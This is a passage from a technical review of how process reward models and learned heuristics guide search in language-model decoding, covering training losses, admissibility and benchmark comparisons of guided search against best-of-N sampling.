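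In experiments, Golowich and colleagues found that more accurate scores gave better samples in a task where they could calculate the correct distribution. SMC with 32 particles was also at least as accurate as best-of-32 on most of the problems in MATH-500. But when they varied how sharply the PRM separated good prefixes from bad ones on ten of the MATH-500 problems, scores further from the true averages often led to more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. That loss counts as an error in the theorems, but it does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer.

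## Training scores to meet the conditions

Researchers have turned each of the conditions for guided search into a training loss. Training reduces the average loss on the training data, but the guarantees require a condition to hold at every prefix, or at least at every prefix on certain paths. Researchers can check every state of a small puzzle after training, but a decoder's tree is far too large to check this way.

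### Training on the max condition

The method in Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), alternates between two losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of finished responses, which teaches the model which responses people prefer. The second takes a prefix p from a preferred response and penalises the difference between its score and that of its highest-scored child:

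½ · [s(p) − max s(pa)]².

The first loss sets the scores of finished responses, and the second passes them back towards the root. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the learned score equals the best-completion value, by the earlier argument for the max condition.

The maximum normally takes too much computation to find. An ordinary reward model returns one score per text, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single training prefix would need 32,000 runs. FaRMA's model has the same architecture as a language model and returns a score for every possible next token in one run. *A\* Search Without Expansions* (Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues, 2021) similarly reduces computation for puzzles, using a network that evaluates all the children of a state without generating them.

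This design also speeds up decoding. FaRMA runs the reward model once per token, while the older methods in the comparison scored each of ten candidate tokens separately. The table gives the average reward, measured by a separate reward model, and the total time for 100 summaries or 50 dialogue responses.

| Method | Summaries: reward | Minutes | Dialogue: reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
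| Base model alone | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Guided by a full-response reward model | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 | 26 |
| Guided by scores with inherited labels | 1.56 | 31 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Guided by average-completion values | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| CARDS (resamples passages with low rewards) | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Base model retrained with PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

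FaRMA was several times faster than the other guided methods. On summaries, it also had the highest reward of the guided methods and matched retraining with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. On dialogue, its lead over inherited labels was no larger than the standard errors of about 0.18. CARDS can get a higher reward by rejecting more passages. With its strictest threshold, its reward reached 2.60 on summaries, but it took 78 minutes.

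Rewards and running times don't reveal how closely the score meets the max condition. To see what the remaining violations could cost, let

gap(p) = s(p) − max s(pa),

and suppose that finished responses have exact scores. Greedy guidance always moves to the highest-scored child, so the score falls by exactly gap(p) at each step. The final reward is therefore s(root) minus the sum of the gaps along the path. On the path to a best response y*, the next prefix scores no higher than the top child, so the reward of y* is at most s(root) minus the sum of the gaps along *that* path. Subtracting one from the other gives

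loss ≤ (sum of gaps on the greedy path) − (sum of gaps on the path to y*).

If no gap is larger than 0.001 in either direction, greedy guidance loses at most about 0.2 over 100 steps. But a small average gap doesn't guarantee small gaps along these two paths because, as with a small average error, a few values can still be very large. For example, greedy guidance can lose everything if it reaches a prefix that scores 1 but whose children all score 0.

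FaRMA's second loss also uses only prefixes of preferred responses, but the maximum covers every possible next token, including many that never follow that prefix in the data. Selection bias inflates this maximum. If 32,000 tokens are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors, the maximum is too high by about four standard deviations on average. The second loss trains the parent's score to match the inflated maximum, and the same can happen at each earlier step.

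### Penalising pessimism

Admissibility forbids errors in only one direction, so an obvious approach is to penalise those errors more heavily in training. When the training target is the true distance to the goal, as it often is in puzzles, the extra penalty only counteracts the network's own errors. In decoding, the target usually comes from randomly sampled completions, so the penalty also changes what the score measures.

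Suppose the base model completes a prefix correctly with probability q, and the label is 1 or 0 according to whether one sampled completion is correct. If squared errors count c times as much when the score is too low, the expected loss is smallest at

s = cq / (cq + 1 − q).

A quantile loss instead penalizes the score by τ per unit when it is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high. The score that minimizes the expected loss is the τ-quantile of the reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, that quantile is 1 if q is above 1 − τ and 0 if q is below it.

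| Success rate q | Ordinary squared loss | Low scores penalised 10 times | Low scores penalised 100 times | Quantile loss, τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |

All four prefixes are viable, so an admissible score must give each of them at least 1. A score trained with the asymmetric squared loss stays below 1 unless the base model always succeeds. Like the soft value, it ranks prefixes in the same order as the average-completion value. A score trained with the quantile loss is 1 for each of the last three prefixes, so it doesn't distinguish between them, and it is 0 for the first.

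Several recent papers train reward models to estimate uncertainty. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) fine-tunes a PRM to output several quantiles, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, for the base model's probability of success. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) learns a full quantile function, so nobody has to fix the levels before training. These quantiles describe uncertainty about the average outcome, not the best one. If a prefix is known to succeed 5% of the time, every quantile is 0.05, although its best-completion value is 1. *Know What You Don't Know* also uses a low quantile, which lowers the score and moves it further from admissibility.

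*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, checks upper bounds. It groups similar predictions and tests whether the predicted upper bound exceeds the actual probability in each group. A bound can pass this test and still be too low for individual texts.

### Heuristics that are admissible almost everywhere

Planning researchers have also studied a weaker condition, *likely admissibility*, which Ernandes and Gori introduced in 2004. *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics* (Marom and Rosman, 2020) defines a likely-admissible heuristic as one that has probability α of not overestimating the cost of any given state. If the best path has L states, A* returns an optimal solution with probability at least α^L, which is the same bound given earlier for one path with independent errors.

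Marom and Rosman trained a network to predict both the remaining cost and the spread of its error, then used a low quantile of the prediction as the heuristic. The table shows results on 100 standard positions of the 15-puzzle, whose shortest solutions average 53 moves.

| Heuristic | Solved optimally | States generated |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance (admissible) | 100% | 363 million |
| Learned, α = 0.95 | 67.8% | 79 million |
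| Learned, α = 0.9 | 65.2% | 29 million |
| Learned, α = 0.5 | 52.3% | 5.3 million |
| Ordinary network, no error estimate | 10.9% | 3.1 million |

For α = 0.9, the formula guarantees an optimal solution only 0.4% of the time, below the 65.2% that Marom and Rosman measured. The formula counts every overestimate on the best path as a failure, but the search often still finds an optimal solution when the overestimate is small. They also acknowledge that α is not the true probability here, because they trained on solutions that were not always optimal. Ernandes and Gori had solved 63.9% of a different set of positions optimally, using four networks trained on optimal solutions.

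In *Obtaining Approximately Admissible Heuristic Functions through Deep Reinforcement Learning and A\* Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2021) corrected a heuristic after training. Their network overestimated the distance for 71.37% of a million 15-puzzle states. The correction reduced this to 0.0019%, and A* then found a shortest solution for all 500 test positions of the 15-puzzle and all 500 of the larger 24-puzzle. Without the correction, the share of shortest solutions was up to 31.5% lower.

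The correction uses unfinished A* searches, in which the lowest f on the frontier is a lower bound on the true distance if the heuristic is admissible. Agostinelli and colleagues start with a bound of zero for each state in a sample and lower the network's heuristic until it no longer exceeds any of the bounds. They then run A* for a while, raise the bounds, and repeat until the bounds stop rising.

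This method would achieve little in decoding with an outcome reward. In a puzzle, every move adds to g, so the bounds rise as the search goes deeper. In decoding, steps would add nothing to g, so the bound would start at the maximum reward and stay there until the search had covered nearly the whole subtree. If the objective included the base model's log probability, each step would add to g and the bound could improve sooner.

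*Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) trains a network to estimate cost, penalising overestimates 100 times as heavily as underestimates and slightly lowering each training target. On the 8-puzzle, an ordinary network overestimated the cost of 34% of the test states, and the network trained this way overestimated none. Sahay also checked all 512 states in a small version of the puzzle Lights Out, where the ordinary network overestimated 13.5% and the new one none.

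A* with the ordinary network nevertheless found a shortest solution in every test of both puzzles, so the admissible network could not improve the solutions in these tests, and it required more search. In Lights Out, A* expanded 329 states on average with the admissible network and 206 with the ordinary one.

Sahay's final safeguard is to subtract the largest overestimate found on a validation set. To measure overestimates, he compares the heuristic with the number of random moves used to scramble the puzzle, because the true distance can't be greater than that. This check, which he describes as conservative, can miss overestimates. If ten random moves leave a puzzle four moves from the goal, an estimate of seven is three too high but still below ten, so the check misses it. Testing a PRM against sampled completions has the same weakness, because the best completion may not be among them.

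### What the certificates cover

*Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** predicts the distance to the goal by classification, with one class for each number of moves. Its loss gives full credit for probability placed on the true distance and partial credit for probability placed on shorter ones. The paper tests it on four simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube, for which tables of exact distances exist. The usual classification loss led to overestimates for 0.2% to 15% of states, and the new loss for 0.00003% to 0.009%.

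The reduction makes the heuristic less informative in most cases. In the largest version, the average estimate fell from 8.44 to 7.45, while the true average is 8.51. About 10,000 of its 511 million states still had estimates that were too high.

In *Optimal Search with Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues eliminate the remaining errors. They use the same kind of classifier but take a low quantile of its predicted distribution as the estimate, lowering the quantile until no state in the table is overestimated. In another version, they train a second network on the states that the first overestimates and use the lower of the two estimates. Two networks were enough for a table of about 500 million states. On the 15-puzzle, A* expanded about 110,000 states on average with the networks, compared with 857,000 with a conventionally compressed table of similar size.

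The proof of admissibility checks every entry in a table of known distances, which the networks compress. A decoder has no such table, so it would have to rely on a statistical guarantee. The sample-size requirement described earlier grew with the number of nodes in the graph, but *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** also derives one that depends mainly on the size of the network. Its leading term is proportional to the number of layers times the number of weights. For a PRM with 28 layers and 7 billion weights, this product is about 200 billion, so the theorem would require an impractical number of training problems even if it applied to such a model. The guarantee would also limit only the expected loss over new problems, not the loss on any particular one.

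*Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search* proposes a weaker guarantee, that with high probability the solution costs at most w times the minimum. Its framework works with any search algorithm that produces a sequence of solutions.

### Training the order instead of the value

If the search only needs prefixes in the right order, the loss can compare pairs of prefixes directly. Chrestien and colleagues take each state on a known optimal solution and pair it with every other state that would be on the frontier at the same time. For decoding with an outcome reward, the loss for a prefix p of the best response and a competitor q becomes

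log(1 + exp(s(q) − s(p))) = −log σ(s(p) − s(q)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a judgment that p beats q. A preference-trained reward model therefore uses a suitable loss, but its training pairs are usually the wrong ones for search. In the earlier counterexample with inherited labels, the best response's prefix p lost two of its three comparisons because two poor responses also began with p. Chrestien and colleagues' method would train only on the comparison that p wins, so the learned score would order the prefixes correctly.

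They give several reasons why ranking should be easier to learn than cost. When the search ranks states by the heuristic alone, any order-preserving transformation of a perfect heuristic is also perfect, so many more functions are acceptable. Dead ends only have to rank below the right path, whereas regression on cost has to fit an infinite value or a large substitute. The number of training pairs also grows with the square of the number of states. They estimate from standard bounds that ranking error should shrink faster by a factor of about √n for n states, but they call this rate illustrative because pairs from the same problem are not independent.

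The method needs a known best response for each problem, and the training comparisons conflict when a problem has several. If one correct solution starts with P and another with Q, the first trains the score to rank P above Q and the second trains it to rank Q above P. The loss then can't reach zero, and the score may end up higher for whichever start is more common in the data. Such conflicts are probably common in decoding, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways. One remedy would be to leave out competitors that rollouts have shown can lead to a correct solution.

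A low ranking loss also does not bound the lost reward. It reflects that q outranks p, but not whether choosing q lowers the reward by 0.01 or eliminates it. A ranking loss of zero would guarantee a perfect search only on the training problems.

### Search visits unfamiliar prefixes

All these methods train on one set of prefixes, but the search then chooses different ones. Because of selection bias, it tends to choose prefixes whose learned scores are too high.

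Suppose that one prefix in 1,000 is a dead end that the scoring model ranks above every good prefix, and that these errors are independent. A test on ordinary text would find an error rate of only 0.1%. But greedy guidance with six candidates at each of 20 steps scores 120 prefixes, so it has an 11% chance of meeting at least one dead end, which it will then choose. A beam search that scores 64 candidates per step has a 72% chance of meeting one. Once a search chooses a dead end, it extends text that the base model might rarely have produced by itself, so the later scores may be unreliable too.

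A validation test that finds no violations can therefore be misleading. If 10,000 independent test prefixes contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The chance of a violation on a path of 20 prefixes would then be at most about 0.6%, but only if the path resembles the test data. Sahay states the same limitation for his heuristics, whose calibration assumes that the validation puzzles cover those encountered in use.

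A natural remedy is to run guided search, label the prefixes it visits with new rollouts, retrain the score on them and repeat. Each round can correct the overrated prefixes found in the last one, although the new score may overrate others. The ranking loss covers only part of this problem, because its training pairs include the competitors that the search would generate while it stays on the best path, but not the prefixes it reaches after leaving that path.

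Errors in the labels can also carry over from one round of training to the next. Marom and Rosman alternated between solving puzzles and training on the solutions. With an ordinary network, training on unnecessarily long solutions made later estimates too high, which helps explain why this version solved only 10.9% of the test positions optimally. Searching with a cautious quantile during training reduced the problem. In decoding, the best reward found by a search can similarly be below the true best-completion value, and training on it would make the score too pessimistic.

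Marom and Rosman also chose training puzzles where the network was uncertain, which they measured by how much its predictions varied when they sampled different weights. With the same number of training puzzles, this method solved 60.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 51.4% for the best of six schedules that made the puzzles harder at a fixed rate. The network's separate estimate of the noise in its data could be highly inaccurate on states unlike those in training, so they replaced it with a constant when the predicted distance was unusually long.

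An ensemble, which combines several models, can help if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of two models underrates 5% of viable prefixes. If the errors are independent, a single model underrates at least one of the 20 prefixes on a path 64% of the time. Using the higher of the two models' scores for each prefix reduces this to 5%. If both models learned from the same false labels, they may underrate the same prefixes, and the second model then adds little protection.

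The right way to combine the scores also depends on the search. Using the higher score brings best-first search closer to admissibility but makes greedy guidance more likely to choose an overrated dead end. Using the lower score reduces that risk but can make best-first search stop before it reaches the best response.

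## What experiments with process reward models show

No PRM is known to meet the conditions for guided search, so only experiments can show whether today's scores are good enough to help. The most informative experiments compare search with best-of-N, which uses the PRM only on finished responses. If a PRM judged prefixes well, search should give better answers than best-of-N for the same amount of generated text.

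### One PRM on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues made this comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to AIME. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They describe three possible kinds of PRM, each of which calls for a different search:

- The PRM ranks next steps correctly by the chance that they are viable. Greedy guidance then works, provided it samples enough candidates.
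- Only the scores of finished responses are informative. The decoder should then return the finished response with the highest score.
- The scores of unfinished prefixes are informative but noisy, so the PRM underrates some viable prefixes and overrates some dead ends. It is then unclear which search is best.

The table gives the average accuracy, the total number of tokens generated, and how often the method reached a finished response.

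| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 by final score | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Greedy guidance, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy guidance, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.8% | 202 | 98.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Best-first search, 8 candidates | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |

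No search method beat best-of-8. Beam search came close but generated about two and a half times as much text. Greedy guidance with six candidates was the only search that generated less text than best-of-8, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower. Raising the number of candidates to 20 more than tripled the text generated without improving accuracy.

Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a prefix, completes it, and uses the PRM's score for the finished response to update the value of every prefix on the path. One benchmark, MMLU-STEM, lowered its average because it scored 31.7% there, compared with 74.0% for best-of-8. On the other 22 benchmarks it averaged 73.0%, compared with 72.6% for best-of-8, but it used eleven times as many tokens.

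Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM's final scores are the most reliable and that its earlier scores are useful but noisy. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a response and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the PRM's training problems, than on the other benchmarks.

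Some of this decline would occur even with a perfect score, because the outcome is still open early in a response. Suppose that half the prefixes at some depth succeed with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. Even the exact average-completion value would then have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcome. Near the end, when the outcome is almost settled, a perfect score would have a correlation close to 1, so the correlation of 0.5 there is clearer evidence of error than the decline is.

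The experiment also confirms that adding up step scores is a bad way to rate a response, since it rewards extra steps. Best-of-8 selection by the sum was 67.6% accurate, and the sum had almost no correlation with correctness (0.02). A response's lowest step score correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.58.

### Why best-first search did so badly

Best-first search used the same PRM as greedy guidance but solved far fewer problems, mainly because it often failed to finish. If unfinished responses counted as wrong, about 87% of the finished ones were correct, though these probably came from easier problems. Best-first search's responses averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.7 for best-of-8.

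A likely explanation is that the PRM's scores are not comparable across depths. Greedy guidance compares only siblings, which are at the same depth. After ten expansions along one path, best-first search compares the eight newest prefixes with 63 shallower ones. Suppose the scores along a sound solution fall gradually from 0.95 to 0.80 as the steps get harder. Greedy guidance isn't affected if the siblings' scores fall too, but best-first search returns to any early alternative that scored 0.88 once the current path's scores drop below that.

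Going back to an earlier alternative can also be the right decision. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) illustrates this with a proof search in which the current path's score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The search switches to an alternative that scored 0.6 and finds the proof there. Switching helps if the drop reflects a real problem with the path, but not if scores tend to fall with depth anyway.

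Cinquin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Another possible explanation is that the search used its budget on rewordings of the same early steps, a problem described in the section on admissibility.

A version meant to favour deeper prefixes was 48.1% accurate. But its formula in the paper multiplies the score by the maximum depth minus the prefix's depth, which favours *shallower* prefixes. Unless this is a misprint, the test doesn't show whether a bonus for depth would help.

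### Search falls behind as the number of samples grows

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling at different scales. They fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and guided each with either a PRM or a value model that predicts the final outcome. With a beam of width b, the search sampled eight continuations of each prefix and ended with b finished responses, which they compared with b independent samples. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished response.

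Search did better than repeated sampling when the number of responses was small. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by over 20 percentage points with one response, but it was behind at 16 responses and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at 4 responses and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows how the gap depends on difficulty, using DeepSeekMath on MATH. Positive numbers mean that search had higher coverage.

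| Score and number of responses | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search therefore did worst on hard problems, where guidance would help most. The gap was wider when the problems were also unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

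The comparison favours search in one respect, because sampling eight continuations at every step generates roughly eight times as much text. If both methods generated the same amount of text, repeated sampling would overtake search sooner. But measuring coverage favours repeated sampling. Thirty-two independent responses are more likely to include a correct one than 32 responses from a beam search, which vary less because many share a beginning. A decoder without a checker still has to pick one response, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how often it would pick a correct one.

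Their analysis of failures comes close to a direct test of the rank condition for beam search. They ran searches of width 8 with 64 candidates per step, completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as viable if any completion was correct. In 77–89% of the failed searches, at some step the base model generated viable candidates but the value model ranked them all too low to survive. In the remaining failures, the base model generated no viable candidate at some step. Wrong pruning was more common when few candidates were viable.

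When Yu and colleagues increased the number of candidates at the first step to 256, more problems had a viable candidate, but the search kept one only slightly more often, and in some cases less often. A larger pool would not make the search worse if the errors in the scores were independent and equal in size, so certain kinds of wrong step probably get scores that are too high.

They also tried choosing the survivors at random, favoring high scores less as a temperature setting rises. At a temperature of 10, a candidate scoring 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0. This nearly random choice kept a viable prefix more often than taking the top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on unfamiliar Level 5 problems. If a quarter of the candidates are viable, eight random picks include at least one about 90% of the time, whereas the top eight may all be versions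 of the same mistake. However, this result covers only single decisions, and a search that chose at random throughout would have no guidance.

### The base model matters

*Know What You Don't Know* also compares best-of-64 with beam search at similar compute, again using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Best-of-64 sampled 64 full responses, while beam search kept 8 prefixes and sampled 8 continuations of each. The last two base models in the table were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes long solutions and often corrects itself.

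| Base model | MATH500, best-of-64 | MATH500, beam | AIME, best-of-64 | AIME, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 66.4% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 86.8% | 11.7% | 21.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 13.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 82.8% | 26.7% | 13.3% |

On MATH500, beam search won with all four ordinary models and lost with both reasoning models. The AIME results, from 60 problems over two years, show no clear pattern for the ordinary models.

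The reasoning models did much better when the search sampled fewer continuations. An adaptive version used a recalibrated PRM to decide how many continuations each prefix needed. With R1-Llama-8B, it solved 85.4% of MATH500 and 30.0% of AIME while sampling at most about half as much as ordinary beam search. It also beat best-of-64. The result fits the theory of selection bias, since a smaller set of candidates is less likely to include an overrated one, but recalibration may also have contributed.

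### A search that beats voting

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a score specifically for long reasoning. They cut solutions at random points, had a small R1-trained model finish them, and labelled each result as correct, incorrect or unfinished. A value model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from 2.5 million examples to predict the small model's chance of success, or average-completion value.

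Their search repeatedly samples two 4,096-token continuations of each prefix and keeps the higher-scoring half. At the end, it takes a vote among the answers in the finished responses, with each response weighted by its score. The table compares this search with the same weighted vote among independent responses. Both methods used 256 responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on 120 competition problems.

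| Score | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model trained on long reasoning | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference-style model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A plain majority vote solved 39.7%. Search generates about as much text as independent sampling, and scoring adds less than 1% to the computation, so this is a fair comparison at about equal computation. Search's lead of 2.5 points amounts to three problems and is modest compared with the reported variation of 1.0 to 1.4 points. But choosing blocks at random gave worse results at every budget, which suggests that the value model's guidance helped.

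The two existing PRMs gained almost nothing from search, although they are larger. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because long reasoning is too unlike the PRMs' training data. How accurately a PRM scores the kind of text being searched therefore seems to matter more than its size.

Wang and colleagues also varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens, and 4,096 worked best. Responses could not exceed 16,384 tokens, so with 4,096-token blocks the search discarded unfinished prefixes at most three times. Longer blocks give the search fewer chances to lose the last viable prefix, and they give the value model more text to judge.

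The final vote was equally important, because the search lost its advantage when it returned the single highest-scored response instead. One overrated response can have the highest score, but it can rarely outvote many responses that agree on another answer. Voting requires a program that can check whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays.

Part of the gain may come from more responses finishing within the length limit. Up to half of the base model's responses reached that limit, and search reduced the average length from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens. The value model had learned to give low scores to text that was unlikely to finish.

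With larger base models, Wang and colleagues compared search only with a plain majority vote. Search scored 56.4% and the vote 50.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 61.0% and 59.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model. These figures do not separate the effect of search from that of the weighted vote.

### Results from 2026

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent advantage for step-level search. Their PRM scores a step only after processing the text that follows it, so greedy guidance must first complete each of its eight candidates. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, this search averaged 55.0% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.0% for best-of-8.

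It also processed 61% more tokens per problem. Without the completions, the two methods processed nearly the same number of tokens, and greedy guidance led only narrowly, 48.6% to 47.8%. Most of the larger lead comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where a 4-billion-parameter version of the PRM reached 85% with search and 63% with best-of-8. On the other five benchmarks, search with this version leads by an average of 1.7 points. With a 14-billion-parameter version, search has almost no lead when AMC is excluded.

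Zhang and colleagues also report results for six older PRMs. Greedy guidance did worse than best-of-8 with all six, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Among the other methods described earlier, A*-Decoding beat best-of-N with Llama models but not with Qwen models. Joo and Klabjan report that their noise-resistant search outperformed outcome-level and step-level baselines in 14 of 16 settings.

Proof assistants such as Lean offer better conditions, because they can check every finished proof exactly. If a wrong proof gets too high a score, the search can waste time on it but cannot return it as the answer. When Lean rejects a proof, *VERITAS* (2026) keeps the steps before the first error as a new prefix, which a learned critic then scores. Lean guarantees that these steps are valid, but not that the base model can complete them into a proof. The search also drops prefixes that the critic scores as infeasible,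 so an error by the critic can still remove a prefix that leads to a proof.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that proof searches differ mainly in how much they add at each expansion, from a single command to a whole proof sketch. This is the same choice as setting the block size in ordinary reasoning.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) gives one example of learned guidance with exact checking. On a problem from the 1971 Putnam competition, value-guided search found a proof after 5 expansions, while random tree search needed 45. The value model achieved this by concentrating the search on the root, where the base model writes a new proof from the beginning, so good guidance on this problem was close to repeated sampling.

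*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) compares search with best-of-N on a stronger base model, GPT-5. GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, and the system ran each idea to measure its effect. With the same number of samples, up to 240, search that built on earlier results beat best-of-N from the second round onwards. However, this search revises complete ideas after testing them, so it shows the benefit of feedback from real outcomes, not of scores for unfinished text.

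### Measuring the errors directly

Accuracy alone cannot show which condition a score violates. Some studies therefore compare PRM scores with the share of sampled completions that succeed. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − success rate of the guided model = (score − success rate of the labelling model) + (success rate of the labelling model − success rate of the guided model).

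A PRM might score a prefix 0.80 when the model that produced the PRM's training labels succeeds from that prefix 75% of the time and the guided model succeeds 30% of the time. The total error is 0.50, but only 0.05 of it comes from the PRM's failure to learn its labels. The other 0.45 is the difference between the two models' success rates.

They measured both parts on problems that combine text and images. With the labelling model itself, errors were centred on zero on familiar problems but were much larger on an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. With a weaker model, the scores were too high on average. Lowering the scores where several predictors disagreed reduced the mean squared error from 0.209 to 0.173 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. They did not test the lowered scores in step-level search.

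*Know What You Don't Know* also found mostly overestimates. On MATH500, the mean squared error ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 depending on the base model, or a typical error of 0.3 to 0.5. Overestimates accounted for 71–92% of the squared error on MATH500 and more than 95% on AIME.

These overestimates are relative to the average completion's value, so they don't make the scores admissible. If the base model completes a prefix correctly 10% of the time and the PRM scores it at 0.6, the score is 0.5 above the average completion's value but 0.4 below the best completion's value of 1. Sampling methods depend on the ratio between the score and the true average. Overestimating all siblings by the same factor would do little harm, but neither study reports how much the factor varies between siblings.

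The table lists measurements that would test the search guarantees more directly.

| Measurement | What it would test | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the best-placed viable prefix at each depth | Whether a given beam width is enough | Yu and colleagues record whether the top 8 of 64 include one |
| Lowest score along each correct response | How much reward best-first search could lose | Cinquin and colleagues plot the lowest step scores of correct and incorrect responses |
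| Rises and falls of the score along correct responses | The max condition and A* consistency | Isolated examples only |

Ranking viable prefixes takes a lot of compute. With 64 candidates per step and 16 completions of each, a ten-step search requires about 10,000 completions per problem. Even then, a viable candidate that rarely succeeds could look like a dead end because all 16 of its completions could fail.

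The other two measurements need no new completions when the reward depends only on the final answer, because every prefix of a correct response is known to be viable. Researchers who have run best-of-N with a PRM already have the necessary scores. Plotting these scores by depth would also show whether they tend to decrease over the course of a correct response, which would test the proposed explanation for the failure of best-first search.
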